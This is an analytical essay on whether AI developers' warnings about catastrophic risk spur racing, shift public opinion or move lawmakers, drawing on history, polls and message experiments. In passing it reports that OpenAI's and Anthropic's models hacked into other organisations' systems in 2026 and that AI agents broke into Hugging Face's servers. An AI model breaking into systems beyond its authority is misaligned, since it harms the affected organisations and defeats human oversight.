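The harm in this case was small, mainly because the programme failed. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, al-Qaeda could not recruit the scientists it needed, and the American-led invasion forced it to abandon its laboratory. The claim that such weapons were easy to make, which Zawahiri had picked out, was misleading as well as dangerous, since Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and had also failed with anthrax. Officials could have asked for better defences without saying on television that the weapons were easy to make. Similarly, AI developers who warn about misuse can explain to the public why a safeguard matters and tell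 only defenders which attack has become easy.

### AI companies founded out of concern

In March 2009, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had made a fortune from Skype, spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Tallinn had been sceptical that AI threatened humanity's existence, but the meeting persuaded him. He then became an early funder and board member of DeepMind, which started in 2010. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" and to steer the technology towards safety from inside (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, 2023).

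In early 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind get funding when few took the idea seriously. The newsletter Smoking Robot, which reproduced the post, interpreted it as Altman's retaliation against Yudkowsky for accusing people like him of dooming humanity. The post was a jab as well as testimony, but Tallinn's account supports the part about DeepMind.

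Private emails give better evidence about OpenAI, because the writers were not trying to impress the public. On 25 May 2015, Altman told Elon Musk he thought that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In a November email that OpenAI later published, he described planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

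OpenAI was competing before it had built anything. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to the whole team and suggested raising everybody's pay by $100,000 to $200,000. Two months later, Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because he feared it would win, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In an October 2022 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit and that Willison quotes, Altman recommended to OpenAI's board that it release a small model people could run themselves, partly because this would make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

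Anthropic repeated the pattern. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and Tallinn led their first funding round of $124 million. Even then, he said that he welcomed a safety-focused company but that "this is proliferation". In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic admits that safety research on the largest models could speed the release of dangerous technology. Some of its founders had already helped discover that AI improves predictably with scale, and had led the training of GPT-3 based on that finding. On the other hand, Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and chose to study it before offering it to the public.

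Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but by July he was building a rival to OpenAI. He and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and Hagy (2023) attributes their race to this shared fear. Tan's "saviour premium" describes their reasoning well. Each founder accepted the danger, distrusted whoever was ahead, and decided that someone more careful should build powerful AI first.

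Even without the warnings, commercial investors would probably have funded something like Anthropic, given that Google put $300 million into it within about two years. Money from people worried about AI probably mattered more in 2010, when few investors would fund work on AGI. In a forum discussion, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, one commenter thinks that OpenAI did speed up AI but asks what other effects of that size alarm about AI has had. Another replies that market forces would produce AGI sooner or later anyway. That reply overlooks timing, which matters most because even two extra years would be valuable to people trying to make the technology safe.

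The warnings very likely added competitors at the frontier and led some to start earlier, though nobody can say by how many months. Of the three cases, this one should worry a developer most, because the people giving the warnings meant well and their listeners understood them, yet several of those listeners later funded or founded the companies now in the race.

### From regulators to defence ministries

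Hassabis now describes the result as the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history, with a rivalry between states underlying it, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). When a developer frames that rivalry as a matter of national security, a different part of government takes charge. Scholars of international relations call this securitisation. A regulator asks whether a product is safe enough to sell, and can order tests or keep it off the market, whereas a defence ministry asks what will happen if an enemy gets it first. The ministry usually relies on procurement, secrecy and denying supplies to rivals, and it seldom has the power or the wish to slow its own side down.

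When Bush took over the uranium work, it got a new name, the S-1 Committee, and much stricter secrecy. He considered consulting Einstein on a technical problem but decided against it, partly because officials thought Einstein was politically unreliable. Einstein had signed the warning but had no say in what the government did about it. A developer that presents its model as a security threat may get a minister's attention within days but, like Einstein, have no say in what the government does next.

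In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the security case in a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and warned that nobody yet knew how to control systems much smarter than people. But he also expected superintelligence to decide wars, thought China could easily steal the companies' secrets, and wanted the US government to take charge through something like a new Manhattan Project. He thought a comfortable American lead would improve safety by giving the US time to be careful. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The recommendation fits his argument, but others were making the same case, and the timing doesn't show that he caused it. Two years later, private companies still run frontier AI development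 in the US.

A warning about the dangers of racing can also draw a reader's attention to the competition itself. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which competition with China pushes American developers towards losing control of their systems. According to Rodriguez, it had over a million readers within weeks, including Vice President JD Vance. When an interviewer asked Vance in May 2025 whether the United States could pause if it had to, he worried that China might not pause too.

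Events other than warnings can also prompt race framing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched recent American ones, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call". Many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot dead. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each is as likely to die as to win.

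Roussel and colleagues find the reverse in their model, where the temptation to cut corners is greatest when two states are nearly level. The disagreement arises because the racers have different options. Goldstein and Salib let the racers call off the race together, and concede that without this option both should "run like mad". In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses its course alone. Telling two governments that they are nearly level could therefore help if they are already negotiating, and do harm if they are not.

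### Caution at home and a lead abroad

In his essays, Amodei asks for both restraint and an advantage over adversaries. In a June 2026 essay, he called for compulsory testing of frontier models and for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains, deny them to adversaries and tighten controls on chip exports. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Amodei compares governments to Treebeard, the slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, whom two hobbits must rouse against an army cutting down his forest. He means the army to stand for unregulated AI, but a reader already thinking about China can easily take it to stand for China.

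The two requests are compatible in principle. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, so a country without them falls behind, and a leader with a long lead has time to stop and test. In Stafford and colleagues' model, controls could also make both sides safer if they left China so far behind that it wouldn't gamble on catching up.

But a lead makes AI safer only if someone uses the extra time for safety. An American company that is twelve months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival and two months ahead of its nearest American one can pause for about two months before it loses its place. Export controls lengthen only its lead over the Chinese rival. Unless American companies agree to slow down or a law requires it, most of the extra time goes unused, and the controls simply help one side win. Bostrom's rule for leaders in military technology is that, to keep a lead as long as possible,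 they should push the frontier only as fast as needed to stay acceptably ahead. The same rule can be used to test a developer that wants export controls for the sake of safety, which should be willing to say in advance how much it would slow down if they worked.

A rival can also infer a country's plans from its export controls. Szilard took Germany's halt in uranium sales as proof of a bomb project, and a Chinese official could draw a similar conclusion from an American halt in chip sales. China's foreign ministry has repeatedly described the controls as an attempt to hold back the country's development. If Chinese officials read Amodei's proposals the same way, they will hear his warnings about AI from someone they believe wants China to lose.

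There is much less evidence about how Chinese readers view developers' warnings than about how they view the controls. The Fudan University centre's remark about the timing of Anthropic's share filing suggests doubts about the company's motives. But one university centre can't speak for China's policymakers, and a scholar who suspects the warnings are marketing may still agree about the danger. It remains unclear whether American warnings have made Chinese officials more cautious or more eager.

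### Would saying less help?

The attention hazard of a warning shrinks as AI gets more attention from other sources. If a government has a 95% chance of noticing AI's military value on its own, a warning can raise that chance by at most five percentage points. By late 2026 every major government knows that AI is powerful, and the reaction to r1 shows that an ordinary product release can alert a superpower. The evidence for this argument is therefore good for states, but it is weaker for small groups looking for a method of attack, because knowing that AI is powerful doesn't tell them how to attack with it. Bostrom also warns against assuming that an idea can do no further harm once it is public, because every new discussion makes it more salient.

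Silence also has risks. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. A developer that suddenly stopped discussing a danger might reveal just as much to its rivals. Silence would also leave the discussion to people who favour racing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited the Alibaba chief executive's plans to spend more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence.

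That exchange, which Roussel and colleagues describe, supports only half of the case for speaking up. Together with the reaction to r1, it shows that people will argue for racing whether or not developers warn anyone. It doesn't show that warnings weaken the argument for racing, and in this instance an opponent made that argument in response to a warning.

A developer might be able to warn of the danger without advertising the advantage. It could say that nobody knows how to keep control of such a system, whichever country builds it, and leave out what the system would do for its owner. It could avoid saying how easy an attack has become, which is what Zawahiri noticed. It could also ask for a specific joint measure, whereas Einstein asked for faster experiments. The payoff model supports this advice, since such a warning would raise the perceived loss without raising the prize. The historical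 cases are weaker support, because in none of them did similar listeners hear different versions of the same warning. A developer would also struggle to follow the advice consistently, because foreign governments can read the share prospectus in which it promotes those advantages to investors.

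## Do warnings change what the public and lawmakers think and do?

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London in what *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the biggest protest to date about AI risk alone.

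Many people, then, can accept a warning while very few act on it. A warning can affect agreement (whether people accept a statement about the danger) and salience (how high the issue ranks among the things they care about and act on). It can also affect whether they support a particular policy and whether they take action, such as voting, writing to a representative, signing a petition or protesting. Pollsters mostly measure agreement and policy support, because respondents can express both in seconds without giving anything up.

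### Agreement before and after September 2026

Most Americans now say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published a week after Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could do so. In an online poll of Americans that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as Common Dreams reported in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report on the same poll by the Russian state agency Sputnik, 17% thought this outcome almost certain, 46% called the risk large or moderate, 15% called it small and 7% saw none.

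The ten-point difference between September's 63% and October's 53% may come from the polls' wording rather than from the warnings. YouGov asked how likely the disaster was, while Public First asked how big the risk was. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably answer "unlikely" to YouGov and "moderate" to Public First.

Repeating the same question gives a better comparison. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. In September the figure was 53%. The March poll reached 1,397 adults by telephone and had a margin of error of 3.3 points (*Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust, new poll finds*). If September's sample was about as large, the two-point drop is within the margin of error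 for the difference between the polls, which is nearly 5 points, so the warnings had no detectable effect on this answer.

Fear of extinction may have changed more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 42% of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61% in September 2026, while the figure for conservatives barely changed. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry in the same week as several warnings. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems that summer, and the polls can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the hacks.

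People also don't necessarily fear what developers stress. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A chief executive who warns about loss of control is therefore stressing the danger that fewer Americans put first.

### What happens when researchers control the warning

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether warnings cause concern. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits,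 and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the stories would differ only in topic.

The five existential headlines slightly raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale, but this result was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and 69 tests at the usual 5% level would produce three or four false positives by chance.

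The experiments mainly tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The second experiment gave this claim some support: participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11. Its reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29, which rules out a fall of more than roughly 0.2. Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

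So the distraction claim looks wrong about individual readers, at least just after they have read a few headlines. It could still be right about institutions, since a small government office may struggle to staff two investigations at once, even if readers can easily worry about two risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

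A longer, live warning produced a bigger change in a much less typical audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's anonymous estimates, from before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded "largely unimpeded".

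The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people with matched answers, 29 gave a higher probability afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. The change was largest among the 15 who had heard little about the subject before, of whom 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered it.

About 180 people attended, so the matched group was only half the audience. If nobody else changed their mind, the average shift across the room was about three points. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters who were given the same sentence in a 2023 YouGov poll. Kestin and Soares had no control group and did not ask again weeks later, and they concede that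 some people may have felt pressure to give the speaker's answer. Soares was also the speaker, so he had an interest in the result. The survey is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' views that evening, but it did not measure whether anyone would do anything about AI risk.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

The most useful experiment for a company deciding whether to speak or fund someone else to do so would show the same warning to three random groups, attributing it to a chief executive in one, an independent scientist in another and a politician in the third. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the speaker, and the Harvard audience heard only Soares.

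Polls on trust are a rough substitute, and their results are bad for AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 74% had little or none. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain view the big AI companies unfavourably. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that across five countries 42% of people thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

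However, people can distrust AI leaders and still believe their warnings. If 73% of Americans worry about human survival and 74% distrust AI leaders, then at least 47% do both. Some of them may distrust the companies because they believe what the companies say about the danger and see them building the technology anyway. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, interprets the Politico poll as a sign that most Americans believe AI leaders' warnings. The poll is consistent with that, but respondents may equally have been listening to Bengio, former employees or the news about hacked servers.

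### Support for a policy depends on the price

Large majorities of Americans support restraint in AI development, but support is lower when they are asked to accept a specific loss. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 81% said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports that when Fox News asked registered voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development and moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China, about eight in ten chose careful development. But when Public First asked whether it would be acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries in order to make AI safer,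 only 43% said it would.

| Choice put to Americans | For caution | For speed | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 |
| Safety, or staying at the forefront of innovation | 81% | 14% | International Business Times, September 2026 |
| Careful development, or speed to stay ahead of China and others | about 80% | about 20% | Balara, December 2025 |
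| Pausing more advanced AI, or continuing for its benefits | 48% | 31% | Sputnik, September 2026 |
| Falling behind other countries for safety, or taking risks to lead | 43% | 37% | Sputnik, September 2026 |

Support is almost twice as high in the Fox poll as in the Public First poll, though both questions mention foreign competition. Fox's respondents could choose caution and still hope that America would win, while Public First's had to accept losing. Public First's 43% is therefore probably closer to the support a government would keep if it slowed down alone and its opponents campaigned on that.

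Under an international agreement, rivals would slow down too, so slowing down would carry less risk of falling behind. Some of the 37% who preferred to take risks to lead might support a joint slowdown, and a developer that wants coordination could commission a poll to find out.

People also disagree about how far restraint should go. In the Quinnipiac poll, which offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

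Much of this support came before the September warnings. In May 2026, 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The share who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In August, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation (Rutgers University, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 2026). Because so many people already favour regulation, a warning can add few supporters. It could do more by making existing supporters care enough to act.

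### Why broad agreement can produce little legislation

Suppose a lawmaker has 1,000 voters who divide as Americans did over safety standards: 860 in favour, 90 against and 50 undecided. If 1% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, she would win about 9 votes and lose 18 by backing standards, so opposing them is safer. Persuading all 50 undecided voters to support standards would add only half a vote, if 1% of them also voted on the issue. If the share of the original supporters who vote on the issue tripled to 3%, she would win about 26 votes by backing standards, more than the 18 she would lose.

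The percentages of voters who would switch are invented, but AI does seem to have had low salience. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked Britons to list, without prompting, the three things most likely to wipe out humanity in the next century, and estimated that 9% would name AI. Climate change came up for 58% and nuclear weapons for 42%.

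Newspapers and broadcasters covered the warnings for weeks in September 2026, which may have changed this. But the high numbers in that month's polls came from questions like "how concerned are you about AI?", which don't measure how many people would have raised the subject themselves.

People can also believe that AI is dangerous without worrying about it much. *Effective AI Outreach* cites older American surveys in which 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, while fewer than 10% worried about AI a lot in everyday life. The post argues that everyone in the 22% ought to worry a lot, and treats the gap as an opportunity for outreach. A less hopeful explanation is that some people pick "moderately likely" from a list without believing it firmly enough to affect their daily lives. More information would then have little effect, because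 they have already accepted the claim and set it aside.

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when few voters rank an issue highly, lobbying and officials' own preferences mostly decide the policy. Companies that would have to pay for a rule follow its drafts closely, while most of the 86% never hear that a draft exists. Supporters also have to agree on what they want, and the voters in the Fox poll who wanted care agreed much less about who should regulate. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,320 Americans in June and July 2026, thinks the public is waiting to see what politicians will do, which could cause a long delay if politicians are waiting for voters to insist.

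### Which messages lead people to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues believe that campaigners have relied too heavily on warnings of extinction. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Google search data fit their account but don't prove it. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025 apart from a few small peaks, while searches for "AI regulation" jumped in August 2025, when the news media were widely covering a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

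An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among 18-to-24-year-olds.

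This method only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how much any of the 18 would mobilise people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower its average. An odd sentence about an AI therapist did this to the mental health theme, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same to that theme. Most importantly, Trippenbach and colleagues inferred mobilisation from what people said would move them, not from anything they signed or wrote. Their own focus groups give a reason to doubt that inference, because participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

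The same caution applies to the audiences they recommend. They used answers to 15 questions in the five-country survey to sort respondents statistically into 20 groups, then chose five that were more worried about AI, or more exposed to it at work, and more inclined to civic action. They concentrate on two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", an estimated 20.2 million people, use AI eagerly but fear for their jobs. "World Guardians", an estimated 31.2 million, are older, better off and more worried about society as a whole. Both groups vote and take part in civic life more than most people, but the team selected them partly for that reason, and their activity on other issues doesn't show whether they would act on AI.

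Social Change Lab, a British research group, came closer to measuring behaviour in a preregistered, randomised trial published in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing takes a few clicks, especially for someone already filling in a survey, but it is still an action. The group had also planned an American experiment, according to its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*.

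Extinction came last in two tests that used different methods in different countries. This is fairly strong evidence that it was a poor way to recruit the general public at the time. The results differ on jobs, which came first in one test and well behind environmental harm in the other. Local fights over data centres fit the British ranking. The Annenberg survey found that about 49% of Americans oppose building new ones in their area, and a petition against one in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Marching through London takes more effort than signing a petition, so the two turnouts aren't directly comparable. But the town's residents had a definite target, a decision they could influence and a deadline.

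Both experiments were also run before AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. If so, the break-in may have made people more worried about loss of control. Repeating either experiment could show whether extinction still ranks last.

### Briefing lawmakers

A few dozen lawmakers can matter more than thousands of petitioners, and campaigners can meet them individually. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns openly about extinction, reported briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, including members of the devolved legislatures. With a team of three, it eventually persuaded more than 100 from several parties to publicly support binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. That would be about 7% of the two houses at Westminster,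 even if all of them sat there.

This is an impressive number of signatures for such a small team. It also counts against the idea that extinction is too frightening or strange for politicians. But the briefings and supporters were counted on different dates, so the two numbers don't give a success rate. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, and some might have signed after reading an email. ControlAI had no comparison group. It could create one by listing 200 lawmakers, briefing a random half immediately and the rest three months later, and asking all 200 to sign between the two rounds.

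A signature also commits a lawmaker to less than a vote does. The British government had promised a law on powerful AI before the campaign began, and its AI bill has stalled. The supporters may have kept attention on the issue, or the campaign may have made no difference to the bill.

Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen called in September for the United States to "pump the brakes" until it had rules, with compulsory safeguards and testing, Common Dreams reported in its article on the Politico poll. He said this after the warnings, but only a comparison with his earlier positions could show whether they changed his mind. Amodei says Mythos persuaded officials after years of argument had not, which suggests that a demonstration is more persuasive than a briefing, though he is describing his own company's product.

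### Extinction, or jobs, children and fraud?

The message tests support campaigners who want to talk first about harms people already recognise. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over those harms will lead to broader laws. A scandal over a chatbot linked to a suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and whistleblower protection, which would also help with larger dangers. They compare this to how worries about dirty air, energy and wildlife merged into a single environmental movement.

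Politicians may respond to public concern about AI with measures that don't slow its development. A parent worried about what a chatbot may tell her son might want an age limit, a worker might want retraining or compensation, and a pensioner who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam might want her bank to refund her. A government could do all of this while companies developed AI as fast as before. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns like theirs could lead only to parental controls and content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to deal with catastrophic risks.

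Loss of control is especially easy to miss in this way because it can begin before there is a product. Neither age limits nor a test required only before public release would have applied to Anthropic's unreleased Model 2. California's requirement to report on models used internally does cover such a system, but few people worried about their children or their jobs would think to ask for it.

Those who prefer to lead with extinction can also point out that the two messages don't compete for people's concern. Hoes and Gilardi's results support this, and the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses those results to argue that one worry about AI tends to reinforce another. In a small practical example, PauseAI organised the London march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against existing harms, and each group supplied about half of the marchers.

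The best risk to emphasize probably depends on the audience. A minister with an hour to spare can follow an argument about extinction and ask how to respond, whereas someone scrolling through her phone is more likely to stop for something about her job. Campaigners who start with a familiar harm can still choose a remedy that also covers unfamiliar ones. Before supporting a bill, they could ask whether it would apply to a powerful model that a company never sells.

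Developers have less freedom than campaigners to choose the more popular message. If a company's leaders believe that AI could end human civilisation, but the company talks publicly only about jobs because jobs poll better, it leaves out the danger it has the strongest duty to warn people about. It could reasonably explain that danger plainly itself and leave mobilising the public to groups that people trust more.

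## Can a warning come too early, split people by party or provoke a backlash?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei accused some people who shared his fears about AI of setting back their own cause. When worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, he wrote, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. They used language that reminded people of religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was bound to follow and would leave the issue polarised and gridlocked. By 2025, AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions.

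Amodei offers this as an impression, and there are other explanations. The United States had a new administration, DeepSeek's r1 had alarmed Washington, and investors in AI had begun paying for political campaigns. "Gridlocked" also describes Congress better than the states, since California and New York had passed transparency laws by then. But he is right that a sincere warning can weaken later action. People may stop listening after a false alarm, take sides by party, give up hope, or rush to pass bad laws.

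### False alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei and Clark both worked there at the time.

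OpenAI had described the staged release as an experiment and admitted that it was unsure about the danger. The episode still became a common example of AI hype, probably because people remembered the headlines and forgot the qualifications. The caution did little direct harm, since it delayed one model by nine months. Any lasting damage was to the credibility of later warnings, which sceptics could compare with this one.

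In 2023 some people working on AI risk feared their outreach might have been "too successful too soon". If AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, by about 2028 the public would have seen many useful products, some familiar harms and no catastrophe. Politicians who had spoken up would look foolish just as the most dangerous period began. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so the warnings would seem wiser every year. But impressive products that do no visible harm can also make people worry less.

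That argument was about a world of slower AI progress. AI has since advanced faster, and the hacking incidents of 2026 gave people something concrete to worry about. Public concern is higher than in 2023. None of this refutes the argument, and a long plateau in AI could still cause the predicted embarrassment.

Meteorologists have worried for decades that false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. In about three quarters of American tornado warnings, no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. Most older research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found that people kept responding despite false alarms. But for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. Their estimate implies that where a county's false-alarm rate was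 ten percentage points higher, the odds of people taking any protective action were about 18% lower. They urge significant caution about this result. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, found no such link and concluded that the concern "may be overblown".

Residents in both studies thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, perhaps partly because the National Weather Service does not tell the public when a warning turns out to be false. An AI developer's rivals and critics will point out its false alarms. Forecasters also get a quarter of their tornado warnings right, which helps to keep people's trust, while nobody can build up a record of correct warnings about human extinction. False alarms therefore probably reduce trust in AI developers more than trust in forecasters. Developers can build a record on smaller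 dangers, such as cyberattacks, if they make predictions that outsiders can check.

People also judge a false alarm by whether the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, the largest group described a justified warning that didn't come true. Another 35% described a warning without good cause, and a few of them talked of lies. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the La Soufrière volcano in the Caribbean justified although no eruption followed, whereas failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake and Whakaari brought lasting criticism. Compliance falls most when people treat each alert as a yes-or-no prediction.

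Stating a probability helps keep people from ignoring warnings after false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice on a series of simulated nights. Slightly reducing false alarms made little difference to how often they followed the forecast's advice. When the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, they followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

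If a developer gives a probability of catastrophe, people can also work out how much a quiet year, one without a catastrophe, should change their minds. Suppose you think a developer who puts the chance at 10% a year and a sceptic who puts it at zero are equally likely to be right. One quiet year should lower your confidence in the developer only from 50% to about 47%, and five quiet years to about 37%. If the developer had said 90%, one quiet year should lower your confidence to about 9%. You can't do this calculation if the developer says only that catastrophe "could" happen. It would also help if the developer said in advance which test results would make them less worried.

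A good alarm system produces some false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this idea to explain why pain and anxiety so often seem excessive: the response usually does little harm, while missing a real danger can be fatal. If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a $40 loss, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 2.5%, even though as many as 39 in 40 alarms may be false. If the precaution costs $10, the risk must be above 25%. So a developer can ask for incident reporting on thin evidence, but needs much better evidence to ask for a halt, which is far more disruptive.

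People can also give a correct warning but ask for action too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that a slowdown in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. This is a good objection to pausing for alignment research, but a weaker one to using the time to set up testing bodies and reporting rules, which governments can do before the dangerous models exist.

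### How a danger becomes a party issue

In the late 1990s, Gallup found Republicans and Democrats about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008, Democrats were more likely to say so by over 30 percentage points. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president that year, still campaigned for a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits. A similar bill passed the House in 2009 with only eight Republican votes, but the Senate did not pass it.

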